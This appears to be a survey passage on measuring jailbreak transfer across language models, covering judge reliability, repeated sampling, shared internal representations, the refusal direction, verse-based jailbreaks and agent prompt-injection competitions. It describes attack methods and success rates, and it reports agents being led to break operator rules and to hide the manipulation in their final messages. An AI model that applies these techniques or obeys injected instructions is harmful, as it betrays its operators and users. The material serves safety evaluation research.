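Judges that count every non-refusal as a success can be badly wrong. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for an attack that translated requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic. Most of the answers were vague or incoherent. The researchers then had five people rate 1,361 answers to a range of jailbreaks and compared these ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with those of automatic judges. One automatic judge, which searched for refusal phrases, scored the answers 0.48 higher than people did on average. Its ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 also tended to disagree with the human ranking (correlation −0.39).

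Their own judge, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether the answer refuses and rate how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

If the model refuses, "refused" is 1 and the score is 0. An answer also scores 0 if it contains nothing specific or convincing. On average, this judge's scores were within about 0.01 of the human ratings, as were those of the HarmBench classifier.

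Souly and colleagues suggested that older judges overstate jailbreaks' success because jailbreaks often make a model less capable. They tested 37 jailbreak methods on a model with its safety training removed, so that refusals would not affect the results. The methods that best overcame other models' refusals tended to produce the worst answers. The same methods lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. An attack that makes every model less capable can therefore appear to transfer to every model if the judge only checks for refusals.

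*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can differ between scoring methods. The researchers tried eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Alibaba's Qwen3, with 50 requests per model. For requests translated into languages that are rare in training data, a search for refusal phrases gave 144 successes out of 150 (96%), while a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's criteria gave four (2.7%). They also read a set of 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

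Part of this gap may arise because the attack produced several answers per request and the judges did not all select among them in the same way. The researchers also had not checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels on a large scale. But a judge can also miss successes. For an attack based on a fictional scenario, a third judge, a specially trained classifier, found no successes in 150 cases, while the Qwen3 judge found 56.

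Using the same judge for every model does not make a comparison fair if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect in a formula. If p is the true success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful, then on average

reported rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

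In their example, two equally vulnerable systems appear to have attack success rates of 46% and 60%, although the true rate p is 0.5 for both. The judge reports 60% if it counts 90% of successful attacks (t = 0.9) and 30% of failed ones (f = 0.3) as successes, and 46% if t is 0.76 and f is 0.16. If a transferred attack never worked on either system (p = 0), the same error rates would produce reported transfer of 30% to one system and 16% to the other.

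Subtracting the rate for plain requests, as Meade and colleagues did, removes this error only if the judge makes the same mistakes on plain and attacked requests. The mistakes may differ, because meaningless suffixes can produce odd replies that judges misclassify as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a study in which two judges often misread a harmless style of reply from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 but rarely made this mistake with other models. Comparisons between developers are especially prone to such errors because each developer's models refuse in their own style.

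### Repeated tries and the best of several attacks

A model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large evaluation and sent each one 50 times to a small Llama 2 chat model, at a setting that made its answers very random. With no jailbreak, 83% of the requests got at least one answer the judge counted as harmful. The original evaluation had reported 31% for a single try without a jailbreak and 88% for its best jailbreak. The judges were not identical and many of the requests were fairly harmless, but repetition alone may account for much of the jailbreak's apparent success.

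Nguyen and colleagues did the same with 50 more clearly harmful requests, at an ordinary level of randomness. Llama 2 refused every request when asked once. After 100 tries each, the Qwen3 judge flagged a harmful answer to half of the requests, while one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. If a researcher tries a transferred jailbreak 100 times per request but each plain request only once, some of the apparent transfer will come from the repeated attempts.

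The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request outperformed the fictional scenario by 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five candidate answers, the fictional scenario did better, by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate starting points to one, so the number of answers may not be the only reason for the reversal.

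Counting only the best of several attacks, as Wei and colleagues did in 2023, can also hide differences between models. When Souly and colleagues chose the most successful of their jailbreaks for each request, the average scores were 0.95 on GPT-4o, 0.99 on GPT-3.5 and 0.96 on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which makes the three models look about equally vulnerable. But one of the attacks scored 0.70 on GPT-3.5, 0.23 on GPT-4o and 0.05 on Llama 3.1, while another scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on all three.

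Only the results for individual attacks can show whether models share a weakness. If an attack scores about the same on models from OpenAI and Meta, that is good evidence of technique transfer. The strongest methods in the study used a language model to rewrite or argue for each request. They worked even on a model that Meta had trained with preference optimization, so resistance to suffixes evidently did not extend to well-worded persuasion.

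### Different requests and changing models

Two studies may also get different results because they use different requests. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, contains 520 requests, 24 of which are for bomb-making instructions. A model trained especially thoroughly to refuse such requests would look safer than it is. Companies also prohibit different things, so one company's model may answer a request because the company allows it. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about politics against OpenAI's policy. Answering would have clearly broken the policy for only one of them, and two were plainly acceptable.

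To avoid this, Souly and colleagues kept only requests that all the major developers prohibited and that their latest models refused. The resulting set of 313 requests is enough to estimate an average score to within about five points either way with 90% confidence. Meade and colleagues used 25 requests in their main tests, which by the same calculation gives a margin of about 16 points in the worst case. With so few requests, a modest difference between two models may be due to chance.

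Developers can change closed models without notice, which also makes transfer hard to measure. Meade and colleagues put little weight on their GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results because OpenAI might have patched the models against suffixes, and because outsiders cannot see which filters or hidden instructions a service uses. A judge model that runs on a company's servers can also change, so rescoring the same saved answers may give a different success rate.

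### What a comparison between developers has to hold fixed

A sound test of exact transfer requires choosing the jailbreaks before seeing how they perform on the target models, confirming that each one works on its source model, and then keeping the wording fixed. Reporting each attack separately also helps, as does using several source models, because the choice of source greatly changed the 2023 results. Attacking each open target directly would show whether it resists the method in general or only attacks developed on other models.

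Researchers should give every model the same requests, chosen so that all the developers prohibit them and all the models refuse them when asked plainly. They should also collect the same number of answers per request from each model, with the same randomness setting where the service lets them choose it. Plain requests need as many tries as requests that use the attack. For technique transfer, where the attacker may adapt the wording, researchers must spend equal effort on each model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that collecting an equal number of answers does not ensure equal effort, since some attacks also use other models or long computations to prepare each prompt.

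The researcher should save the answers and have one judge score all of them, after people have checked a sample from each model and each attack. If the judge's errors differ between models, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a statistical correction. The researcher should also report each model's exact version and the test date. To compare safety training, the researcher has to turn off external safeguards or find another way to tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal. Outsiders usually can't do this for a closed model without the developer's help.

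One verified harmful answer is enough to show that a model can be broken. Explaining why it broke requires more than a careful table of transfer results, because the researcher also has to vary the training while keeping other things equal. Meade and colleagues partly did this by starting from Meta's own pretrained network.

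## 2025 to 2026: shared representations as an explanation of transfer

Transfer tables record models' inputs and outputs. From 2025, several groups of researchers studied the internal representations of open-weight models to find out why jailbreaks transfer between them. A model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. If two models represent text in similar ways, a prompt that one mistakes for a harmless request might fool the other too.

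Angell and colleagues tested this idea on 20 open-weight models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters: seven Llama models from Meta, seven Gemma models from Google and six Qwen models from Alibaba. A later version of the work, Angell, Brinkmann and He's *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), states its conclusion in the title.

### Measuring jailbreaks and comparing models

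The researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of the 313 requests in Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT benchmark, for a total of 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and the StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1.

Angell and colleagues defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest. For example, if a prompt gets one answer that scores 0.9 and nine refusals that score 0, its strength is 0.09 and its success is 0.9. The researchers used strength for the source model and success for the target model, and they counted the target as broken if any of its ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

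To compare two models, they used 10,000 harmless instructions and no jailbreaks at all. They recorded how each model represented the end of each instruction about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they then listed the 100 others whose representations lay closest to it. A model might place a request for a bread recipe near other requests about baking, for example. Two models are similar if their lists agree:

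overlap = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either model

If two lists of 100 instructions share 50, they contain 150 different instructions in total, so their overlap is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. Lists drawn at random would share about one instruction, for an overlap of 0.005. Before the researchers altered any models, they rarely saw an overlap above 0.5, or about 67 shared instructions.

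The measure comes from 2024 work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed the platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that models trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on images instead of text are converging on the same statistical representation of the world. If the hypothesis is right, rival companies' models will become more alike as they improve, even if the companies never copy each other.

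### Similar models and strong transfer

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Their score, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target model was stronger on the source model than a randomly chosen prompt that did not. A score of 0.5 means that strength on the source model predicts success on the target no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that it ranks every successful prompt above every failed one. For each pair of models, they averaged the scores for transfer in each direction.

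No pair of highly similar models had a low transfer score. Some dissimilar pairs also had high scores, so strong transfer evidently doesn't require similar representations. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the correlation as loose. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which fits the idea that larger models converge. But only six of the 20 models are that large, so the tighter trend comes from 15 pairs, and three of the six models are successive versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama.

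This score differs from an attack success rate because a pair of models could score close to 1 even if the target model resisted 99% of the prompts, as long as the few that succeeded were among the strongest on the source model. Angell mentioned that many of the jailbreaks had quite low success rates.

Two models can also have a high score without sharing a particular flaw. Some of the 33 strategies are poor. One removes the vowels from the request, so even a model that tries to help may be unable to work out what the user wants. If such strategies are weak on every model and others are strong on most, results on any one model will partly predict results on any other. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for separately written programs, whose inputs vary in difficulty as jailbreaks vary in quality. The effect may explain why some dissimilar models had high scores.

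The result is also harder to interpret because some of the models are related. Models from the same family had more similar representations than models from different families, and Angell suggested that a developer may have trained them on the same data or distilled one from another. Of the 190 possible pairs, 57 are of models from the same developer, which probably also had similar safety training. When a jailbreak works on two Llama models, their shared safety training might be the cause, and their similar representations might only be a sign that the models are related.

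An audience member raised the related objection that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse harmful requests only after it. Angell replied that using harmless prompts made the test harder to pass, so a correlation found that way was stronger evidence. He accepted that someone could construct a counterexample. The models that Meade and colleagues built on Llama 2's pretrained network are close to one, because they were much easier to break than Meta's own chat model. Nobody measured how much their representations overlap with the chat model's, but general similarity alone seems unlikely to predict such a difference.

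### Making one model resemble another

A correlation between similarity and transfer does not show whether one causes the other. Angell and colleagues therefore used distillation, as Zou and colleagues had proposed in 2023, to make models more similar, and checked whether transfer increased.

In three experiments, Angell and colleagues trained a student model from one developer to imitate a teacher model from another. Qwen 2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B from Gemma 2 27B. They fine-tuned each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also mixed in about 5,000 examples of the student's own refusals, because fine-tuning on harmless answers alone tends to erode a model's safety training. In his talk, Angell gave figures about a tenth as large. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests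 or jailbreaks.

The overlap between Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Most of the increase came early in training. Distilling one Llama model into another hardly changed their overlap, perhaps because they were already about as similar as their sizes allowed.

The researchers then took the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose in all three pairs, whether the researchers used a low or a high threshold for a strong jailbreak. Angell called the rise "a little bit marginal" in the smaller models, but it was larger in the pair with the largest models.

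The teacher did not change during these experiments, so each of the 10,329 prompts was as effective on it afterwards as before. The set of prompts that were strong on the student did change. Suppose ten jailbreaks work on a student and four of them also work on its teacher, a transfer rate of 40%. If the student learns to resist four of the six that the teacher resists, six still work on the student. Four of those six work on the teacher, so the transfer rate rises to 67% even though no additional jailbreaks work on the teacher.

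One well-known persona prompt worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B but poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it became much more resistant to the prompt, even though the training included no jailbreaks. Distillation can therefore pass on resistance as well as weakness. An audience member asked whether the resistance came from Llama in particular or whether any extra fine-tuning would have had the same effect. Angell did not think there was enough evidence to tell.

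This result differs from that of Meade and colleagues, whose model learned refusals from Meta's answers but did not become resistant to suffixes. The attacks were different, though, and one familiar persona is probably easier to resist than a new automated search.

A further test gives stronger evidence that similarity helps an attacker. Angell and colleagues searched for new suffixes on each student before and after distillation, then tried them on the teacher. In every pair, the suffixes made on the distilled student transferred better. The improvement was small for the smallest student, but Angell described a relative increase of almost 50% in a larger pair and more than that in the largest. Because these suffixes were made after distillation, the result can't come merely from re-sorting a fixed list of prompts.

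Copying can therefore increase transfer between models from different developers, as Zou and colleagues suspected. It is less clear that similar representations are the reason, because distillation also changes a student's style and behaviour, and the experiments did not vary these separately. Transfer also did not closely follow the rise in overlap during training. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring overlap at a single layer, while a model's answer depends on all its layers.

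They also conclude that a company can't stop this by training its model to refuse more firmly, because an attacker needs only harmless answers to build a better practice model, and that it should rely on separate classifiers outside the model. They are right that firmer refusals won't prevent an attacker from building the practice model, since no company can refuse harmless requests. But every teacher in the experiments kept its original safety training, so the results don't show how many attacks from a distilled student would still work on a teacher that its developer had trained to resist them.

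### Persona prompts and ciphers

In a comparison added to the 2026 version of the paper, persona-style jailbreaks transferred "far more often" than those that disguise the request with a cipher. Angell and colleagues say this is because persona prompts are ordinary language, which all the models represent in similar ways, whereas a cipher exploits quirks of a single model.

Another explanation is that a cipher prompt works only if the model can decode it, and several of the 20 models are very small. In Wei and colleagues' tests, encoded requests confused GPT-3.5 but worked about equally often on GPT-4 and Claude, whereas the success of some persona prompts differed between those two. Ciphers may therefore transfer well among models that can decode them but poorly among small open models.

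Not every persona prompt transferred, either. The one that Qwen learned to resist worked very well on between three and six of the 20 models, including the Gemma 2 models, and was not very strong on the rest. The prompt was in plain English, which all 20 models handle well, so the sharp difference in results looks more like a difference in safety training than in how the models represent language.

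### Attacks on the text and attacks on the numbers

Image jailbreaks transferred badly in the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, even though the models had many parts in common. This is surprising if similar representations make text jailbreaks transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It argues that attacks that change a model's input can transfer between models, but that attacks that directly change a model's internal representation can transfer only if the models' representations are aligned.

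They begin with a proof about simplified networks. A network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), which is a list of H numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight from another list, w, and adds up the results:

output = w · φ(x)

Two networks can store numbers differently and still compute the same output, so that no user could tell them apart. For example, suppose the first network represents an input as (3, 1) and uses the weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. If the second stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 3), and uses the weights (0, 1), its output is also 3.

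The two networks give the same output for every input, so if an attacker changes the input to raise the first network's output to 5, the second network's output also rises to 5. If the attacker instead adds 2 directly to the first number of each network's representation, the first network's representation becomes (5, 1) and its output rises to 5. The second network's representation becomes (3, 3), but its output stays at 3 because it does not depend on the first number.

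Swapping two numbers is a simple case of what Gupta and colleagues analyse, which is any rotation or reflection of the representation. Call it Q. The attacker chooses the change δ that does the most damage to the first network for its size, which means a change in the direction of w. The damage to the second network, as a fraction of the damage to the first, is then

transfer ratio = w · (Qδ) ÷ w · δ = cos θ

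Here θ is the angle between w and the rotated version of w. If the rotation is random, the ratio is positive half the time and negative half the time, so on average the attack does no damage. Its expected size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

√(2 ÷ (π × H))

A width of H = 4,096 is common among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fraction under the root is then 2 ÷ 12,868, or about 0.000155, and its square root is about 0.012. An attack that raises the first network's output by 100 points would typically move the second network's output by about one point, and half the time it would lower it. The chance of a ratio of 0.1 or more, in either direction, is less than three in a billion according to another of their formulas.

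As the researchers acknowledge, real models differ by more than a random rotation, so these figures illustrate the argument rather than predict transfer rates. Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on three kinds of system.

They first trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Alterations to the pictures fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one they were made on, or slightly less. Alterations to the numbers in an inner layer mostly failed on the other classifiers, although some at the first layer carried over. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports the same failure on classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

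For language models, Gupta and colleagues used a soft prompt, a series of numbers that they fed in where the representations of words would normally go and that nobody could type into a chatbot. They made soft prompts for eight open models and tried each one on other models with representations of the same width, but hardly any worked. The attack was erratic even on the models it was made for, so some failures to transfer may only reflect weak attacks. For the comparison with ordinary text, they relied on the 2023 results of Zou and colleagues instead of running a matching test on the same models.

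The third test used 16 vision-language models from the collection in which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. The researchers made text suffixes on two models at once and tried them on the other 14, with no images. Some suffixes worked on up to 100% of requests to a model they had not been made on, but a single suffix's success rate could range from 0% on one model to 100% on another. Suffixes seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

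Text and images therefore behaved differently in closely related models. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the adapter, the component that converts the image encoder's output into numbers the language model can use. Each model has its own adapter, and when they compared representations just after the adapter, no two models represented the same pictures in similar ways. An altered picture thus reaches the language model much as a soft prompt does, as a change to its internal numbers. When the researchers altered the adapter's output directly, the attacks did transfer. This explanation covers only models with adapters. For models that process images and text in one network, the researchers suggest that image representations are also too different for attacks to transfer, but they did not test this.

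### How models can agree without sharing coordinates

Angell and colleagues conclude that models from different developers are similar enough internally for jailbreaks to transfer, while Gupta and colleagues find the models' representations so different that attacks on those representations almost never transfer. Despite the apparent conflict, both can be right because they use different measures of similarity.

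Neighbour overlap compares which items are close together in two models' representations and ignores how those representations are oriented. On two maps of the same city, one turned on its side, each station has the same nearest neighbours, but moving two centimetres to the right from the same station leads to a different place on each map. The effect of changing a model's internal numbers also depends on orientation, like the instruction to move right.

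Gupta and colleagues measured similarity between independently developed language models in both ways. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotation, as neighbour overlap does, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Cosine similarity, which compares the numbers in two representations position by position, was below 0.05. Some rivals' models therefore arrange inputs in almost the same pattern, but in unrelated coordinates.

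Attacks on representations did transfer when the coordinates matched. The researchers fine-tuned one small Llama model on three different datasets and saved versions during training, producing 13 closely related models. The models' representations had a cosine similarity above 0.9 and a CKA above 0.99, and soft prompts regularly transferred between models. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that, for models fine-tuned from the same base, the base model's representations predict with about 75% accuracy or more whether a jailbreak will transfer.

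A text jailbreak avoids the problem of coordinates because each model converts the words into its own coordinates. This removes an obstacle to transfer, but it doesn't explain why the same text should work against both models. In the proof, a changed input has the same effect on both networks only because the proof assumes they compute the same function. Chatbots from rival companies compute different functions, and when one refuses a request that the other answers, they differ on exactly the inputs that matter for jailbreaks. The proof therefore leaves open how often text jailbreaks should transfer between rivals, and the suffixes that scored anywhere from 0% to 100% on related models suggest that the rate varies widely.

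### The refusal direction

Angell and colleagues measured similarity on harmless instructions, while other researchers studied the part of a model's activity that is tied to refusing. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that in several open-weight models, refusal depends largely on the refusal direction, which is the average representation of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones. Removing this direction from a model's internal activity made it refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. These interventions are much better evidence than a correlation because they show that the model's refusals depend on the direction.

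A jailbreak could work by making the model's activity point less in this direction, so that the model treats a harmful request as harmless. Ball and colleagues had linked this reduction to the transfer of suffixes. They call the reduction caused by a suffix the "suffix push", and they also measured how far the suffix moves the activity in all other directions.

In an invented example where each representation has two numbers, harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2). The refusal direction is the difference, (4, 0), so it depends only on the first number. If a suffix changes a request's representation from (5, 3) to (2, 4), the first number moves most of the way to the harmless average, which is a strong push. The second number changes by 1, which is the shift in other directions.

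Ball and colleagues analysed 990,000 combinations of a suffix and a request it was not made for on each of four models. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of a successful jailbreak by about 21 on Qwen 2.5, 32 on Vicuna, 37 on Llama 2 and 3 on Llama 3.2. Their measurements together accounted for about 69% of the variation in success on Qwen and 19% on Llama 3.2. The refusal direction is evidently relevant in all four models, but it was least informative about Llama 3.2, where suffixes transferred between requests least often.

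This analysis covered transfer between requests within one model. For transfer between models, the researchers used two sets of 9,900 combinations. When they tried suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen, a stronger push was again associated with higher odds of success, by a factor of about four. They found no significant effects from Qwen to Llama, probably because so few suffixes transferred that there was little to analyse.

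Each model's refusal direction is defined in its own coordinates, so an attacker can't copy the direction from one model and subtract it from an unrelated one. But the same text can push both models away from refusing, each along its own direction. This is a more specific explanation of transfer than general similarity. If the usual safety training leaves many models with one dominant signal for refusal, they have a similar weak point even if their developers never copied from one another.

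The account fits meaningless suffixes best. Angell noted that persona prompts were the most successful attacks in his experiments and doubted that the same mechanism explains them. Some evidence suggests that different kinds of jailbreak partly rely on the same change to a model's internal activity. In an experiment on Vicuna, Qwen 1.5 and MPT, the Alignment Forum post *jailbreak steering generalization* found the typical change that one kind of jailbreak makes and used it to steer the model away from complying. This also helped to prevent other kinds of jailbreak. The experiment did not test whether a text made for one model works on another.

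### Where the similarity comes from

Angell and colleagues argue that transfer results from shared representations and is not "a fragile byproduct of safety training". If they are right, the common cause would lie mainly in pretraining, where a model learns most of what it knows about language. Developers might then be unable to remove that cause by improving their models' refusals. But the finding does not explain why the representations are similar.

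Models from rival companies may have similar representations because they are trained on similar text, which Kolter suspected was why the 2023 suffixes transferred. The platonic representation hypothesis predicts convergence even between models trained on different data. If it is right, any training method that produces a capable model would lead to similar representations, not only the industry's current one.

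A third possible explanation is that some developers had already trained their models on text written by a rival's chatbot. The distillation experiments make this plausible, because fine-tuning on harmless answers from another company's model raised the overlap by 0.10 or more. If this happened, part of the similarity between the models would come from how companies gather data, which they could change. Angell and colleagues could not separate these causes because they studied finished models and had no control over the training data.

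The range of models is also narrow. The 20 models come from three developers, so they allow only three pairings of rival companies. Ball and colleagues studied four models, but Meta made two of them and a third, Vicuna, is built on Meta's Llama 2. The researchers ran all these models without external safeguards, so the results are better evidence about training but don't show whether the same prompts would work against a company's commercial service.

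These studies included no closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Measuring neighbour overlap requires access to a model's internal representations, so outsiders can't check how similar those companies' models are to each other or to the open ones. Two companies could measure the overlap without exchanging models if each ran the same 10,000 harmless instructions on its own model and shared only the lists of neighbours.

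## 2025 to 2026: the same attacks tried on many developers' models

The studies of internal representations used open-weight models from only a few developers. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers tested attacks on a wider range of models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some sent every model identical text, which tests exact transfer. Some adapted the attack to each model, which tests technique transfer. Others let people try any attack they liked, which may show only common susceptibility.

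### Harmful requests rewritten as verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests in verse to 25 models from nine developers. They wrote 20 poems, in English and Italian, on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control over AI. They also had the model DeepSeek-R1 convert 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. Every model received the same texts, once each, at its developer's default safety settings. This tests exact transfer, but without a source model, because the researchers did not write the poems for any one model.

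Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and the researchers report that the votes agreed well with human labels on a sample of 600 answers. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, so they graded their own answers too. An answer could count as unsafe for going along with a harmful request even if it gave no useful help. The table shows the results for the 1,200 converted requests.

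| Developer | Models tested | Unsafe answers, prose | Unsafe answers, verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| xAI | 2 | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| Meta | 2 | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Alibaba | 2 | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Google | 3 | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| All models | 25 | 8.1% | 43.1% |

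Verse more than doubled every developer's rate of unsafe answers, which suggests that all nine had trained their models to refuse harmful requests more reliably in prose than in poetry. But with verse, the rate for DeepSeek's models was almost 14 times that for Anthropic's. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer unsafe answers to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%). DeepSeek-R1's role in writing the verse probably doesn't explain why DeepSeek's models did worst, because Mistral's rate was nearly as high and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the company's other two models.

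The 20 handwritten poems worked more often, with an average success rate of 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 and GPT-5 nano none. The paper's text gives a range of 45% to 55% for Claude models, but its results table lists 10% for Haiku 4.5, 35% for Opus 4.1 and 45% for Sonnet 4.5. The paper does not report results for the same 20 requests in prose, so it is unclear how much the verse contributed to the 62% success rate.

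These poems provide unusually clear evidence of exact transfer, because the paper also gives a success rate for each poem. Two poems each worked on 84% of the models, or 21 out of 25. At most two developers could have had all their models among the four that resisted a given poem, so both poems worked, word for word, on models from at least seven companies. The least successful poem still worked on six models.

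Bisconti and colleagues conclude that the weakness is "structural rather than provider-specific". But they also found that a model's developer predicted its vulnerability better than its size did, and they attribute the differences to each company's safety methods. Both findings can hold if all the companies tend to neglect unusual styles in safety training but some have corrected this much more than others. This would be an example of what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization.

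Some models may have given fewer unsafe answers because they failed to interpret the poems. In the GPT-5 family, the smallest model gave the fewest unsafe answers to the converted requests (1.5%) and the largest gave the most (6.1%). The researchers suggest that small models may fail to work out the request behind a metaphor, much as GPT-3.5 failed to read encoded requests in 2023. But Alibaba's smaller model gave unsafe answers more often than its larger one (69% against 55%), so size alone cannot explain the results.

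The test also included any filters that companies run on their services by default. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gives some idea of how much these filters matter, because its weights are open and others can run it without them. It gave unsafe answers to 9% of the converted requests, not far above GPT-5's 6%, so training alone can probably keep the rate low. However, gpt-oss-120b answered ten of the 20 handwritten poems, while GPT-5 answered only two. Filters or differences in training could explain that gap.

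### Public competitions to attack AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or buy things. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives the agent instructions that conflict with its operator's, either in conversation or hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Some prompt injections are also jailbreaks, because they get the model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Others only get it to break a rule its operator set, as in Uchibeke's payment contest.

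In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models from eight developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the testing company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, or roughly one in 29. The contestants faced 44 scenarios, such as getting an AI medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. They did not know which model they were attacking, but they could see its responses and revise their attacks.

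Contestants eventually broke every model on every kind of behaviour the contest targeted. They could use a different attack each time, so this shows only that all the models were vulnerable, not that the same attacks worked on all of them. To test that, the researchers took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on each of the others. They describe transfer as high, but it varied greatly between pairs of models. Attacks usually worked best on the model they had first broken, and they transferred well between models from the same developer. Attacks that beat the more resistant models also tended to beat the weaker ones, and the weakest models fell to attacks taken from almost any other model.

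Much of this pattern could arise because some attacks are stronger than others, even if the models shared no particular flaw. The replays also started with attacks that had already succeeded, which helps explain why transfer was higher than in Uchibeke's test.

The researchers also compiled 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. The agents broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios after ten. If each attack had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Agents could therefore fail in nearly all scenarios after ten attacks even if no single attack works everywhere.

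*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that most successful attacks were "highly tailored" to one model and one scenario. But some contestants found templates that worked on other models and scenarios with hardly any change. One template, with only the harmful task replaced, succeeded in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Google models and in 33% on models from Meta and Cohere. This is technique transfer across three developers, and it is close to exact transfer.

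### A second competition with newer models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another Gray Swan competition, held with newer models. This time contestants could attack only by hiding instructions in the material an agent was reading. In most scenarios they also had to keep the agent's final message from revealing that anything was wrong. From about 272,000 attempts, 464 people produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models from nine developers.

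Every model was vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

Some of their strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several developers' models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of "fundamental weaknesses in instruction following architectures". An agent has to read its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, and developers want it to respond to what it reads, so the weakness may be tied to a useful ability, as in many-shot prompting. But the researchers caution that contestants could adapt a strategy for the next model after seeing it succeed on one, which may exaggerate how well strategies transfer unchanged.

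The researchers also published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but on none of the closed models. They chose the attacks for this reason, so the set doesn't show how often an attack that works on Qwen fails on all the closed models. They shared most of the other successful attacks only with the companies and two government institutes.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Competitions can't hold the attack constant, because people choose what to try. In May 2026, Xu, Hu and colleagues published *SoK*, a more controlled comparison in which they ran 13 published attacks on ten models from seven developers. *SoK* stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security. The models dated from 2023 to 2025, so several were already old.

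Besides each attack's success rate, they calculated whether its successes were spread across the models or concentrated on a few. They divided the success rate on each model by the sum of the rates on all ten, then squared these shares and added them up:

concentration = sum over models of (rate on this model ÷ sum of all rates)²

An attack scores 1 if it works on only one model, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.10 if it works equally well on all ten, since each model then has a share of 0.1. The 13 attacks scored between 0.11 and 0.16, so they all seem to have worked on nearly every model.

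The individual rates vary much more. The table shows seven of the attacks, and the last column covers a separate test of exact transfer.

| Kind of attack | Average on ten models | Lowest and highest | Concentration | Exact transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by the model's output probabilities | 58% | 0% and 99% | 0.16 | 43% |
| Persuasion | 49% | 10% and 75% | 0.12 | 36% |
| Request rewritten as a harmless-looking task | 67% | 0% and 91% | 0.12 | 32% |
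| Conversation over several turns | 61% | 25% and 80% | 0.11 | 31% |
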